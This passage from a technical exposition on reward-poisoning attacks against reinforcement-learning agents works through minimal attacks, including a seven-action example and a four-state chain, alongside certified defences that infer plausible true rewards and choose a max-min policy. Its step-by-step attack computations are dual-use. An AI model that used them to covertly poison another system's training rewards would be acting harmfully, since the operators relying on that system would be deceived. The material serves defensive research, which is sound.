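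When the designer accepts any admissible policy, the smallest reward change is no larger than the one needed to install a particular admissible policy, since any change that installs that policy is also a solution here. But finding the smallest change is NP-hard, and so is approximating it. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a change within a factor of (|S||A|)^((1−p)/2) of the smallest, for any fixed p between 0 and 1. With p close to zero, this factor is almost the square root of the number of state-action pairs.

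The problem is hard because the designer can choose among admissible policies. For each admissible policy, the reward tables under which it beats every inadmissible policy by the margin form a convex region. There can be exponentially many of these regions, and their union need not be convex, so a search that always moves towards a smaller change can end in a region that doesn't contain the smallest one.

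The hardness proof encodes the classic puzzle of deciding whether some k triples from a given list cover each of 3k items exactly once. Each item becomes a state with a forbidden action that the learner would otherwise take, and each triple becomes a state whose reward the designer can raise. Raising that reward by 1 makes the learner avoid the forbidden action for all three items in the triple. In one further state, the learner comes to prefer a forbidden action if the designer raises too many of these rewards. If the puzzle has a solution, raising k rewards by 1 is enough, and this change has length √k. Otherwise, every successful change is far longer.

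The admissible policy that needs the smallest reward change may also perform poorly. In one test, the learner could reach goals with rewards of 50, 10 and 5, but the designer had ruled out the action that led to the 50. Banihashem and colleagues compared methods by the length of the reward change minus the true score of the resulting policy, so lower is better. Installing the best admissible policy, which headed for the goal worth 10, gave 14.96. A local search that weighed both terms chose a policy that headed for the goal worth 5, which gave 3.82.

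The hardness result offers a defender little protection. An attacker who would accept any of a thousand bad policies may be unable to find the one that requires the smallest reward change, but can pick one of them and easily compute the smallest change that installs it.

### A worked attack on seven actions

The problem is no longer hard when actions don't affect which state comes next, because the designer can then treat each state separately. In each state, the admissible action that takes the smallest reward change to install is the one with the highest true reward. Banihashem and colleagues also give a formula for the smallest reward change in this case, so a reader can work through an attack by hand.

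Banihashem and colleagues illustrate their defence with a task that has one state and seven actions. Action 1 is the best under the true rewards, but the attacker wants the learner to choose action 4, with a margin of 1.

| Action | True reward | Observed reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| 4 (target) | 3 | 8 | +5 |
| 7 | 9 | 7 | −2 |

The attack does not change the rewards of the other four actions, which are all below 7. The change has length √(3² + 5² + 2²) = √38, or about 6.16. The original example is a bar chart without printed values, so the 9 is derived from the average of 22/3 that Banihashem and colleagues report for the three true rewards.

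The attacker has to choose a level x. Rivals above x come down to x, and the target goes up to x + 1. A low x means large cuts, and a high x means a large increase for the target. The squared length of the change is smallest when the cuts add up to the increase:

(10 − x) + (9 − x) = (x + 1) − 3.

This gives 21 = 3x, so x = 7. The two rivals end up at 7 and the target at 8. In a task with several states, each state's formula has the same form, with the 1 replaced by ε† divided by the share of time spent in that state.

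The observed rewards have the same total as the true ones, as they do after any perturbation of minimal Euclidean length. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the ranking of policies, so the smallest change includes no such shift. A defender who knew the true average reward therefore could not detect the attack by comparing it with the observed average. A more useful trace is that both runners-up score exactly 1 below the target, which a defence can exploit.

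Simpler attacks require larger changes. Raising only the target, to 11, is a change of length 8. Leaving the target at 3 and lowering every rival to 2 is a change of length more than 10.6. Rakhsha and colleagues nevertheless use the second kind of attack, which leaves the target's own rewards unaltered, against learners that learn as they act. Once such a learner has settled on the target policy, the attacker rarely needs to alter the rewards it receives. If the learner takes suboptimal actions ever more rarely, the average size of the attacker's changes per step falls towards zero.

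The best attack also depends on how the attacker measures the size of the change. An attacker who wants to keep the largest single change small can install action 4 without changing any entry by more than 4. One who wants to keep the sum of the absolute changes small needs a total of at least 8, and can achieve this by raising only the target's reward. Ma and colleagues likewise found that minimising the sum produces sparse attacks, which alter only a small part of the log.

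Real logs contain many visits to each state-action pair. Ma and colleagues proved that shifting every logged reward for a pair by the same amount is always among the smallest attacks. A larger log therefore increases the attack's Euclidean length without making any single falsified reward easier to spot. If the log had 100 entries for each of the seven actions, the length would rise tenfold, to 61.6, but each entry would still change by at most 5.

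In one experiment, a simulated vehicle-steering task with 400 logged rewards, a change of length 0.73 diverted the vehicle to a destination of the attacker's choice. The rewards themselves had a length of 112.94. This small ratio is limited evidence that the attack is easy, because adding 1,000 to every reward would make the ratio far smaller without making the attack any easier. The score gap that the attacker has to overcome determines how large the change must be.

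### How far the observed optimum is from a tie

The defender, who sees only R̂, can use the same geometry. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest observed score, and let π be another policy. The defender can compute the gap between their observed scores and wants to know how much the true rewards would have to differ from R̂ for π to score as well as π̂.

Write ψ̂ and ψ for the occupancy measures of the two policies. If the true rewards differ from the observed ones by a table of changes D, the gap changes by the inner product of ψ̂ − ψ with D. This is at most the length of ψ̂ − ψ times the length of D, and it reaches that limit when D points exactly along the difference or against it. The nearest reward function under which the rival is as good as π̂ therefore lies at a distance of

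(ρ̂(π̂) − ρ̂(π)) / ‖ψ̂ − ψ‖.

The smallest such distance over all rivals is the *certified radius* of the observed optimum. In an ergodic environment, the neighbour result means the defender only has to compute the distance for the neighbours of π̂.

In the seven-action example, the occupancy measures for always choosing action 4 and always choosing action 1 differ by +1 in one entry and −1 in another, so their difference has length √2. The observed reward gap is 1, so the distance to the nearest tie is 1/√2, or about 0.71. At that tie, both actions have a reward of 7.5. Action 7 is equally close, and the other rivals are further away.

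A defender can certify that action 4 is truly the best if they know that the total change has a length below 0.71. Knowing only that the length is at most 0.8 isn't enough, because the true reward table could then have action 1 slightly ahead. The real change has a length of 6.16, almost nine times the 0.71 radius.

A bound B on the total change limits the damage even when B exceeds the radius. A rival's true score can exceed that of π̂ by at most B‖ψ̂ − ψ‖ minus the observed gap. If the defender somehow knew that the change had length at most 6.16, the loss from choosing action 4 instead of action 1 could be at most 7.7, and the actual loss is 7.

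On the poisoned headline site, the alternating policy's observed score is 0.026 higher than always-plain's. Dividing this gap by 1.23, the length of the difference between their occupancy measures, gives a certified radius of 0.021. The attacker had changed four entries by 0.05 each, a total length of 0.1. If the defender has a cap δ on each entry instead, the defender must divide the gap by the sum of the absolute differences between the occupancy measures. This sum is at most 2, which explains the 2δ in the earlier certificate. Here it is exactly 2, so the defender could certify the alternating policy only if δ were below 0.013.

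The same formula gives the length of the attacker's smallest reward change, starting from the true rewards. To put action 4 ahead of action 1 by a margin of 1, the attacker has to close a true gap of 7 and add 1, which takes a change of length at least 8/√2, or about 5.66. Action 4 must also beat action 7, which raises the minimum length to 6.16.

A large certified radius is not evidence that the data is clean. The distance between two occupancy measures is at most √2, so a successful attack with margin ε† leaves the target policy with a radius of at least ε†/√2. An attacker who changes the rewards more to get a larger margin also gives the defender a larger radius. In the seven-action example, the best and second-best rewards are 10 and 9 in the true table and 8 and 7 in the poisoned one, so the certified radius is 0.71 in both.

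## A defence that infers the true reward from a minimal attack

In the poisoned table of the seven-action example, two actions trail the best one by exactly the attack margin. Banihashem and colleagues built a defence that uses such ties. An attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible stops once the target policy is ahead by the margin, so every rival that the attack had to push back ends up exactly that far behind. A defender who knows this can use the ties to infer which true rewards could have produced them.

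The defender knows the observed reward R̂, the transition probabilities, the attack margin ε†, and that the attacker minimises the Euclidean length of the change to the rewards. It doesn't know the true reward R or whether anyone changed the rewards. It can identify the target policy, which is the one with the highest observed score. As before, every policy visits every state with positive frequency.

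### Which true rewards are possible

R̂ is the closest point to R among the reward tables that satisfy the attacker. These tables form a region with flat sides. Each side corresponds to one neighbour policy ν, and on that side the target policy beats ν by exactly ε†. If R̂ lies on a single side, the vector from R̂ to R is perpendicular to that side, since otherwise the attacker could get closer to R by moving along it. If R̂ lies where several sides meet, the vector is a sum of the directions perpendicular to those sides, each multiplied by a nonnegative number.

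Write ψ_ν and ψ† for the occupancy measures of the neighbour and the target. The target's lead over ν is the inner product of ψ† − ψ_ν with the reward, so the direction that leads straight out of the region through ν's side is ψ_ν − ψ†. Therefore

R = R̂ + Σ α_ν (ψ_ν − ψ†), with every α_ν ≥ 0,

where the sum covers only the *tight* neighbours, those that trail the target by exactly ε† under R̂. The reward tables of this form make up the *plausible set*.

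The formal proof uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard test for a minimum under inequality constraints. R̂ is the attacker's best choice for a true reward R exactly when there are multiples α_ν such that:

- R − R̂ equals the sum of the terms α_ν (ψ_ν − ψ†) over all neighbours;
- no multiple is negative;
- the target leads every neighbour by at least ε† under R̂;
- every neighbour with a positive multiple trails by exactly ε†.

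The minimal attack turns every table R in the plausible set into R̂, because R̂ is closer to R than any other table that would satisfy the attacker. To check this, let R′ be any such other table. The inner product of R′ − R̂ with R − R̂ is a sum of terms, one for each tight neighbour ν. Each term is α_ν times the amount by which the target's lead over ν under R′ falls short of ε†. No lead falls short, so the inner product is zero or negative. The angle at R̂ between the lines to R and R′ is then at least 90 degrees, so R′ is further from R than R̂ is.

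In the seven-action example, always choosing one action puts the whole occupancy measure on that action. The observed rewards are 8 for action 4 and 7 for actions 1 and 7, so the plausible true rewards are

R(1) = 7 + α₁, R(7) = 7 + α₇, R(4) = 8 − α₁ − α₇.

The other four rewards are exactly as observed. The defender started with seven unknown numbers and now has two. Their real values are 3 and 2, which give the true rewards of 10, 9 and 3, but the defender cannot distinguish these values from any others using the observed table.

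The multiples have no upper limit, so the defender can't bound the distance between R̂ and R. For example, if α₁ were 1,000 and α₇ were 0, action 1 would truly be worth 1,007 and action 4 would be worth −992, and the attacker would still have produced the same observed table. None of the difference between two plausible tables is harmless potential shaping, because shaping shifts every policy's score by the same amount and so has zero inner product with each ψ_ν − ψ†.

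Outside knowledge can restore a bound. If the defender knows that all true rewards lie between 0 and 10, then neither multiple can exceed 3, action 4 is worth at least 2, and the change has length at most 7.35. Banihashem and colleagues leave such knowledge out of their model but suggest a Bayesian version that would use it to rule out implausible candidates.

The multiples may also all be zero, in which case R equals R̂. This happens when the target policy already leads by the margin, so the attacker has nothing to change. The observed reward alone therefore never proves poisoning, though it may still be evidence of it. If clean rewards could take any value, two actions would be very unlikely to both trail by exactly the attacker's margin. But rewards are often round numbers, and symmetrical environments produce exact ties without any attacker.

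If every neighbour trails by more than ε†, the sum has no terms, so R = R̂. The defender then knows the true reward and can safely adopt the observed best policy. If some neighbour trails by less than ε†, no attack of the assumed kind produced R̂, so the defender's assumptions are wrong.

This defence depends on recognising exact ties. Banihashem and colleagues count a neighbour as tight if its gap is within 0.0001 of the margin, because their solver is accurate only to about 0.00001. A defender who estimates rewards from a few hundred noisy clicks would have errors far larger than 0.0001 and could easily miss a tie.

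### The policy with the best guaranteed score

The defender now looks for the policy whose lowest true score over the plausible set is as high as possible:

maximise over π the minimum of ρ(π) over all plausible R.

This looks difficult because the plausible set is infinite, but the formula for R makes it simple. Taking the inner product of both sides with the occupancy measure ψ_π of a policy π gives

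ρ(π) = ρ̂(π) + Σ α_ν Γ_ν(π), where Γ_ν(π) = ⟨ψ_ν − ψ†, ψ_π⟩.

The number Γ_ν(π) is the change in π's true score when α_ν increases by one. It depends only on occupancy measures, so the defender can compute it without knowing any rewards.

If Γ_ν(π) is negative for even one tight neighbour, a large enough α_ν makes the true score of π as low as one likes, and π has no guaranteed minimum. If none of these numbers is negative, no choice of multiples can push the true score below the observed one. The worst case is then that all multiples are zero, and the guaranteed minimum is ρ̂(π). The defender therefore discards every policy with a negative Γ_ν and takes the one with the highest observed score among the rest:

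maximise ⟨ψ, R̂⟩ subject to ⟨ψ_ν − ψ†, ψ⟩ ≥ 0 for every tight neighbour ν,

where ψ must be the occupancy measure of some policy.

That last requirement is also a set of linear constraints. The entries of ψ can't be negative, and the time spent in each state must equal the time that arrives there, either from the start or from other states:

Σ_a ψ(s, a) = (1 − γ)σ(s) + γ Σ_{s′, a′} P(s′, a′, s) ψ(s′, a′).

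Here σ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s′, a′, s) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The objective and constraints are linear in ψ, so this is a *linear programme*, which standard software can solve efficiently. To turn the solution into a policy, the defender chooses each action in a state with probability proportional to its entry in ψ.

A solution always exists. A policy that never takes the target's action has no overlap with ψ†, so its Γ_ν is the inner product of two non-negative tables and can't be negative.

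The solution π_D comes with the certificate

ρ(π_D) ≥ ρ̂(π_D).

No policy has a better guarantee than π_D. Since R̂ is a plausible true reward, no policy can guarantee more than its observed score, and any policy with a higher observed score than π_D has no guaranteed minimum. A known bound δ, by contrast, gave the defender no way to improve on naive optimisation. Knowing that the attack is minimal helps more because the defender then knows which way the rewards may have moved, even without a limit on how far.

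The defence is quick to compute for small tasks. On a laptop with 4 gigabytes of memory, Banihashem and colleagues needed 0.05 seconds to compute it for a chain of 4 states and 1.83 seconds for 100 states. Computing the defence for the longer chain took about 14 times as long as computing the attack. The defender's problem has about as many constraints as the attacker's, but the defender must first find the target policy and the tight neighbours. In the worst case, the time grows with the fourth power of the number of state-action pairs, and the method needs a table with an entry for each pair.

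### The seven actions again

Suppose the defender chooses actions 1, 4 and 7 with probabilities p₁, p₄ and p₇ that add up to one. The true score is

7p₁ + 8p₄ + 7p₇ + α₁(p₁ − p₄) + α₇(p₇ − p₄).

To have a guaranteed minimum, the defender must choose action 4 no more often than either action 1 or action 7. The observed score is 7 + p₄, so the defender makes p₄ as large as this rule allows, which is one third. The other actions have lower observed rewards, so using them only reduces the guarantee. An equal mix of the three actions has an observed score of 22/3, about 7.33.

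The terms with α₁ and α₇ cancel under this mix, so its true score is 22/3 under every plausible reward table. The defender therefore knows what the mix will earn, even though it can't tell whether anyone poisoned the rewards or which action is best. Action 4 alone has a true score of 8 − α₁ − α₇, which is actually 3 but has no lower limit across the plausible tables.

The same holds in every task where actions don't affect the next state. In each state, the defence chooses with equal probability among the target's action and the actions tied at the margin, and its true score equals its observed score.

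If the data are clean, the defender gives up 0.67 for this guarantee by mixing, because action 4 is then really worth 8. If the data are poisoned, the defence earns less than a coin toss between actions 1 and 7, which truly earns 9.5. The coin toss guarantees 7, only a third of a point less than the defence does. The max-min rule still prefers the equal mix because the worst case is always clean data, where action 4 is worth including. A defender who is nearly certain of an attack might reasonably accept the slightly lower guarantee.

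### A chain where one neighbour is tight

The earlier four-state chain, with scores of 0.34, −0.42 and 0.03, shows how the defence works when actions affect the next state. The learner starts in state 0 and moves left or right. A move goes as intended 90% of the time, and otherwise the learner lands in one of the other three states at random. The true reward is −2.5 in state 0, 0.5 in states 1 and 2, and −0.5 in state 3, whichever way the learner moves. The discount factor is 0.99.

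The best policy goes back and forth between states 1 and 2. The attacker uses a margin of 0.1 and wants the learner to always go right, which keeps the learner in state 3 for 79% of the time. The smallest attack raises the reward for going right from −0.5 to 0.19 in state 3 and from 0.5 to 0.61 in state 2. It also lowers the reward for going right in state 1 to 0.13 and for going left in state 2 to 0.07.

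The only tight neighbour is the policy that goes left in state 2 and right everywhere else. The plausible set is therefore a half-line starting at R̂, with a single unknown multiple. The multiple's actual value, calculated from the changes in the rewards, is about 1.23. The defence policy copies the target except in state 2, where it goes left 94% of the time.

The table shows the score of four policies under three plausible true rewards, calculated from the rewards and transition probabilities above.

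| Policy | Multiple 0 (no poisoning) | Multiple 1.23 (the actual attack) | Multiple 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right (target) | 0.11 | −0.42 | −2.06 |
| Defence policy | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Left in state 2, right elsewhere | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Left in states 2 and 3, right elsewhere (truly best) | −0.03 | 0.34 | 1.48 |

The first two columns agree with the scores in Banihashem and colleagues' table. Their caption swaps the target's two scores, giving −0.42 as the observed score and 0.11 as the true one. The defence policy has the same score in every column because the linear programme adds as much of the target's behaviour as the constraint allows, until Γ for the tight neighbour reaches zero.

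The last three policies have similar guaranteed minimums (0.03, 0.01 and −0.03), but their true scores after the actual attack differ widely. By choosing the best guarantee, the defender gains at most 0.06 in the worst case and loses 0.31 under the actual attack. The defence is still a large improvement on the target policy, but the max-min rule is not designed to find the policy that is best if an attack did take place.

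### When the attack is not minimal

The certificate depends on the attack being minimal in exactly the assumed sense, and it can fail otherwise, as the poisoned headline site shows. Suppose the site takes the alternating policy's observed lead of 0.026 to be the attacker's margin and applies the defence. The linear programme then produces a policy that shows bait to satisfied readers 51% of the time and only plain headlines to annoyed readers. The defence would certify this policy's observed score of 0.568 clicks per visit, but the policy's true score is 0.551.

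The certificate fails because the attacker's change had a length of 0.1, when a length of 0.082 would have been enough to produce the same lead. The extra change went in directions that the plausible set doesn't include. No attack with a smaller largest entry could have produced this lead, but the defender assumed that the attacker measured size by length. Even so, the defence scores higher than the alternating policy, whose true score is 0.526.

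An attacker who knows about the defence may also deliberately depart from the minimal attack. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) treats the contest with an adaptive attacker as a game over many rounds.

### How much of the loss the defence avoids

A defender can't tell from a guaranteed minimum score how the defence compares with doing nothing. In the 2021 version of their paper, Banihashem and colleagues therefore also studied a policy's *attack influence* (its loss, for short), which is the gap between its true score and the best true score available. In the chain, the target policy has a loss of 0.76 and the defence policy has a loss of 0.31.

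Their bound uses two numbers that the defender can compute. One is Δ̂ = ρ̂(π†) − ρ̂(π_D), the observed score that the defender gives up by not adopting the target policy π†. The other, ζ, is the largest value of

(Γ_ν(π) − Γ_ν(π_D)) / (Γ_ν(π_D) − Γ_ν(π†))

over all tight neighbours ν and all deterministic policies π. As a multiple α_ν grows, the best policy may pull ahead of the defence, while the defence pulls ahead of the target. ζ compares the two speeds. If both are equal, ζ is 1 and the defence stays about halfway between the target and the best policy. The bound is

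loss(π_D) ≤ max{ Δ̂, ζ/(1 + ζ) · (loss(π†) + ε†) + Δ̂ − ε† }.

The first term covers the case where the target policy is truly the best one, so the defence only does harm. The defence's loss is then at most the observed score it gave up. The second term covers all other cases. When the attack has done great damage, the part that matters is ζ/(1 + ζ), the share of the target policy's loss that may remain.

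For the chain, ζ is about 0.70, so the share is 0.41. The bound is 0.33, close to the actual loss of 0.31. In the seven-action example, ζ is 1 and the bound is 3.67. The actual loss is 2.67, compared with 7 without the defence. The defender can't evaluate either bound, because the target's loss depends on the true rewards. But the defender does learn that the defence removes a certain share of large losses, whatever their size.

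When actions don't affect transitions, ζ/(1 + ζ) is at most one half. Raising a rival action's true reward by some amount then lowers the target action's true reward by the same amount, and the defence, which takes both equally often, stays in the middle. With |S| states, the bound simplifies to

loss(π_D) ≤ max{ |S|ε†, ½ loss(π†) + (|S| − ½)ε† }.

In general, no other defence can guarantee a loss smaller than one half of the target policy's loss. Banihashem and colleagues prove this with a single state in which the target action has an observed reward of ε† and k other actions have an observed reward of 0. One of these k actions may be far better than it looks, but the defender can't tell which. Any policy must choose at least one of them with probability 1/k or less. That action's true reward may be a large number η, while the target action's is ε† − η and the rest are as observed. The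 target policy then loses 2η − ε†, and the defender loses at least (1 − 1/k)η. With k = 100, the defender's loss is at least 49.5% of the target policy's, and this lower bound approaches one half as k grows.

### When the defence does worse than no defence

The bound on the loss holds only under the condition that

Γ_ν(π_D) ≥ Γ_ν(π†) for every tight neighbour ν.

In words, no growing multiple may benefit the target policy more than it benefits the defence. The linear programme already ensures that Γ_ν(π_D) isn't negative, so the condition can fail only if Γ_ν(π†) is positive for some tight neighbour. With a single tight neighbour, it can't fail. If Γ_ν(π†) were positive, the target policy would satisfy the constraint, and the linear programme would choose it as the defence because it has the highest observed score.

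Banihashem and colleagues give a simple test that guarantees the condition. Let β be the largest amount by which switching the target policy's action in one state changes the share of time spent in any state, and let μ_min be the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. If β is at most μ_min², the condition holds, and the remaining share of the loss is at most

(1 + 2k)/(2 + k), with k = β/μ_min².

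This share is one half when k = 0 and rises to 1, meaning no improvement, when k = 1. The test is strict. In a task with 100 states, μ_min can't exceed 0.01, so no switch of action may change any state's share of time by more than 0.0001. In the chain, β is about 500 times too large to pass the test, even though the condition holds and the defence removes more than half of the loss.

If the condition fails, the defence can be arbitrarily worse than no defence. For any number, some plausible true reward makes the defence policy's loss exceed the target's by at least that number.

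A small example shows how this can happen. A task starts in state B 90% of the time and in state A otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.5. From A, the target action leads to state C and the alternative leads to B. The task ends after B or C. In B, the learner also chooses between a target action and an alternative, which differ only in reward. Suppose both alternatives are tight, so that switching to either one lowers the observed score by exactly ε†.

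An attacker who wants to keep the learner from going from A to B may make B less attractive by lowering the reward for the target action there. But the target policy collects this reward in 90% of tasks, so its true score is higher than its observed score. The defender sees a tie in B and splits its choices there equally, so it gets only half of the hidden reward. If the tie is a coincidence, each unit of the multiple for A raises the target's true score by 0.0081 and the defence's by only 0.0025. The defender still earns at least the certified minimum, but falls further behind the undefended learner the more the attacker has changed the rewards.

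## Defending without knowing the attacker's margin or cost function

To infer the true reward from a minimal attack, the defender needs to know the exact attack margin and how the attacker measures the size of a change. In practice it may know neither. Banihashem and colleagues also studied a defender who has only an upper limit on the attack margin, called the *defence margin* ε_D. They worked out how much this defender has to know about the attacker's cost function.

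### When an upper limit is enough

The defender now has to consider every true reward that a minimal attack could have turned into R̂ with any margin between 0 and ε_D. For poisoned rewards, this is the same set as when the margin is known, because the defender can determine the margin from the observed rewards.

Let ε̂ be the target policy's smallest observed lead over any neighbour. A minimal attack changes the rewards only enough for the target policy to lead every neighbour by the attacker's margin ε†, so if the attacker changed anything, ε̂ equals ε†.

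The defender computes ε̂ and compares it with ε_D. If ε̂ is at most ε_D, the defender treats every neighbour that trails by exactly ε̂ as tight and solves the same linear programme as before. If ε̂ is larger, no attack within the assumed limit can have changed the rewards, so the defender adopts the policy with the best observed score.

Any defence margin at or above the attack margin therefore gives the same policy and certificate as knowing the attack margin exactly. In the four-state chain, for example, Banihashem and colleagues set ε_D to 0.2, twice the attack margin, with no loss. But if the defence margin is even slightly below the attack margin, the observed lead exceeds ε_D and the defender adopts the target policy, as it would have done without a defence.

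The table shows the true scores in the seven-action example, where the observed rewards are 8 for action 4 and 7 for actions 1 and 7. In the middle column, the true rewards equal the observed ones. In the right-hand column, the true rewards are 3 for action 4, 10 for action 1 and 9 for action 7.

| Defence margin | Defender's choice | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Action 4 | 8 | 3 |
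| 1 or more | Equal mix of actions 1, 4 and 7 | 7.33 | 7.33 |
| (Best possible) | | 8 | 10 |

The upper limit leaves more room for error than a single guess. In the version by Nika and colleagues, who let the defender learn the margin over many rounds, the defender enters one exact value, and overestimating it also leads to a worse policy.

### Choosing the margin means deciding whether there was an attack

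The defence margin ε_D affects the policy only through how it compares with ε̂. A defender who knows that ε̂ is 1 can choose to act as if the rewards were poisoned by setting ε_D to 2, or as if they were clean by setting it to 0.5. A high margin is right if the rewards are poisoned and a low one is right if they are clean, but the defender doesn't know which is true.

No test of the observed rewards can distinguish the two cases, because both produce the same table. Any rule must therefore choose the same policy in both. If that policy takes action 4 with probability p, it loses at least 1 − p when there was no attack and at least 7p when there was, so it can't have zero loss in both cases. The policy that minimizes the larger of these two losses takes action 4 with probability 1/8 and action 1 otherwise, and it loses 0.875 in either case.

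A defender who doesn't know the margin also loses some of the evidence. If the defender knows only that the margin is at most 2, a lead of exactly 1 is no longer suspicious, since every reward table has some smallest lead. Two or more neighbours that trail by the same smallest amount, as actions 1 and 7 do here, are still suspicious. The chain has only one tight neighbour, so its observed rewards lack even this hint.

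The defender can weigh the harm from a false alarm against the harm from a missed attack. In the seven-action example, a false alarm lowers the score by 2/3 and a missed attack lowers it by 13/3, so the defence has the higher expected score if the probability of this attack is above 2/15, or about 13%. In the chain, the losses are 0.08 and 0.45, which puts the threshold at about 15%. The defender has to estimate the probability of an attack from something other than the rewards.

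False alarms lose more reward as the defence margin rises. Suppose action 4 is really worth 8 and the other six actions are worth 0. A defender with no upper limit on the margin treats all six rivals, which trail by 8, as tight. It then picks one of the seven actions at random and scores 8/7 on average, or about 1.14. With an ε_D of 2, it would have ignored a lead of 8 and chosen action 4.

In tasks with one state, the loss from a false alarm is always less than ε_D. If k rival actions all trail the best action by ε̂, the defender's mix of these actions loses k/(k + 1) of ε̂. In an example from Banihashem and colleagues, there is no attack, and the defender sees the original rewards of 10 for action 1 and 9 for action 7. It mixes the two actions and loses 0.5. With more states, the losses in different states add up.

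### What the defender has to know about the cost

A defender who sees only R̂ can infer something about R because the attacker avoided unnecessary changes. Which changes are unnecessary depends on the attacker's cost function. The usual choices are the *p-norms*, which raise the size of each change to the power p, add up the results and take the p-th root. With p = 1 the cost is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is their Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest changes count for more, and the limit is the maximum norm, which counts only the largest change.

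Banihashem and colleagues showed that a defender can make the same guarantees whether it knows the attack margin or only an upper limit on it.

| What the defender knows about the cost | Guaranteed minimum true score? | Computing the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Nothing to compute |
| A p-norm with unknown finite p | Yes | NP-hard |
| Maximum norm | Not for some observed rewards | NP-hard |
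| Euclidean length (p = 2) | Yes | Tractable |
| Sum of absolute changes (p = 1) | Yes | Tractable |

If the attacker's cost function can be anything, it may assign the same cost to every change. Such an attacker can turn any true rewards R into any reward table that installs the target policy. The observed rewards then give no information about the true ones, and every policy's true score may be arbitrarily low.

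**Unknown finite p.** The defender can always guarantee something, but finding the best guarantee is hard. With Euclidean length (p = 2), each tight neighbour adds its own term to the difference between R and R̂, so the defender can check neighbours one at a time. For other values of p above 1, the terms are summed and each entry of the sum is then raised to the power 1/(p − 1), keeping its sign, so the neighbours' effects are no longer additive. Two neighbours that are harmless separately may together push a policy's true score below its observed one, so the defender may have to check combinations.

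The hardness proof encodes 3SAT, the problem of finding true or false values for variables that satisfy a set of three-part conditions. The multiples of the tight neighbours represent the variables' values, and some states represent the conditions. The target policy's true score can fall below its observed score exactly when the conditions can all be satisfied, so even deciding whether it is safe to adopt the observed best policy is NP-hard.

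The counterexample for the maximum norm has one state and four actions. The observed rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the margin is 1. Suppose the true rewards are 1 − x, x, −x and −x, for some large x. To put action 1 ahead of action 2 by 1, the attacker has to shift their difference by 2x, so at least one of the two rewards must change by x or more. The minimum attack cost is therefore x. Changing the rewards of actions 3 and 4 by up to x doesn't increase this cost, so the attacker may raise both to 0.

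The defender sees three rivals that look identical and can't tell which one is good. Any policy chooses at least one of them with probability 1/3 or less. If that is the good one, the policy's true score is at most 1 − x/3, and x has no upper limit.

This failure depends on an attacker who makes pointless changes because the maximum norm doesn't penalize them, and a real attacker might not. But Rakhsha and colleagues describe the maximum norm as the common measure for attacks on a learner that plans from a fixed reward table, which is the kind of learner this defence protects. They consider the sum of the changes over time more relevant for learners that are attacked while they learn.

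**The sum of absolute changes.** Here the defender lists the state-action pairs whose true reward may be arbitrarily lower than the observed one, checking each pair with a small set of linear constraints. Only the target policy's actions can be on the list. The defender then finds the policy with the best observed score among those that avoid every listed pair, and no other policy has a better guarantee.

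Using the wrong norm can invalidate the certificate. In the seven-action example, an attacker who minimises the sum of absolute changes may change only action 4, raising it from 3 to 11. The defender then sees 11 for action 4, 10 for action 1 and 9 for action 7. If the defender assumes the attacker minimised Euclidean length, it treats action 1 as the only tight rival, mixes actions 1 and 4 equally, and certifies a score of 10.5, but the true score is 6.5. With the defence designed for the sum of absolute changes, the defender rules out action 4, takes action 1 and certifies 10, which is the true score.

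### Avoiding the target policy's actions

A simpler rule works for every finite p, even when the defender knows neither p nor any limit on the attack margin. The defender finds the target policy, which has the best observed score, and in every state takes a different action from the one that policy takes. Every policy that does this has a true score at least as high as its observed score.

The reason is that a minimal attack never raises the reward of an action that the target policy doesn't take. Suppose it did. Undoing that one change would lower the observed score of a neighbour policy, leave the target's score as it was, and reduce the cost. The attack would still succeed, so it can't have been minimal. The true rewards of all these other actions are therefore at least as high as the observed ones. (With the maximum norm, undoing a change may save nothing, and the argument fails.)

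To find the best policy of this kind, the defender deletes the target's action in each state and solves an ordinary planning problem with the remaining actions. In the seven-action example, this leaves actions 1 and 7, so the rule guarantees a score of 7, against 22/3 for the Euclidean defence. Its true score is 9 or 10 after the actual attack, but if there was no attack, it loses 1 instead of 2/3.

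The rule also rejects the policy that looks best no matter how large its lead, so whenever the rewards are clean, the defender gives up the best policy because of a false alarm.

In tasks with several states, the guarantee can be worthless. The four-state chain has only two actions, and the target policy always goes right, so the defender has to go left everywhere. If we assume that going left in state 0 keeps the learner there, the learner spends about 82% of its time in that state, where the reward is −2.5. The guaranteed score is about −2.02, compared with 0.03 for the linear programme, and the true score is barely higher than the guarantee. Adopting the target policy would have done far less harm, with a score of −0.42.

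### Two test environments

Banihashem and colleagues tested the Euclidean defence in two small simulated tasks, each time against a single attack.

*Navigation*, an environment by Rakhsha and colleagues, has nine states and two actions. The reward is −2.5 in the first four states (including the starting state), 1 in the next two and 0 in the last three. An action leads to its intended state 90% of the time and otherwise to a random one. The discount factor is 0.99.

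The grid world, modified from one by Ma and colleagues, has 18 cells and four directions of movement. The learner gets a reward of −10 for trying to enter a grey cell, −1 for a white cell and 2 for the goal. Once at the goal, it gets 0 and tries to stay there. Moves fail 10% of the time, and the discount factor is 0.9. The random failures ensure that every policy visits every state, as the theory requires.

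| | Target policy | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | −0.26 | 0.45 |
| Grid world | −1.75 | −0.70 |

The attack margin and the defence margin each ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. Whenever the defence margin was at least as large as the attack margin, the defence scored much better than the target policy, reaching roughly 0.3 in Navigation and −0.8 in the grid world in the best settings. When the defence margin was smaller than the attack margin, the defender scored the same as the target policy, as the theory predicts. Raising the defence margin beyond the attack margin makes no further difference, because the defender uses ε̂ either way. The tests show the benefit of a high defence margin but not its drawbacks, because every test included an attack.

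Banihashem and colleagues also report the minimum score that the defender believes it has secured. This score is highest when the defence margin is too low, so the defender is most confident when it has no protection. The score also rises with the attack margin, because a larger margin requires the attacker to make the target policy look better. It reaches about 3 in Navigation and about 10 in the grid world.

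These observed rewards can't be right, because no true reward exceeds 1 in Navigation or 2 in the grid world. A defender who knew the possible range would see that they were false. For instance, the operator of a site that counts at most one click per visit would notice an average of three clicks per visit.

### Noise before and after the attack

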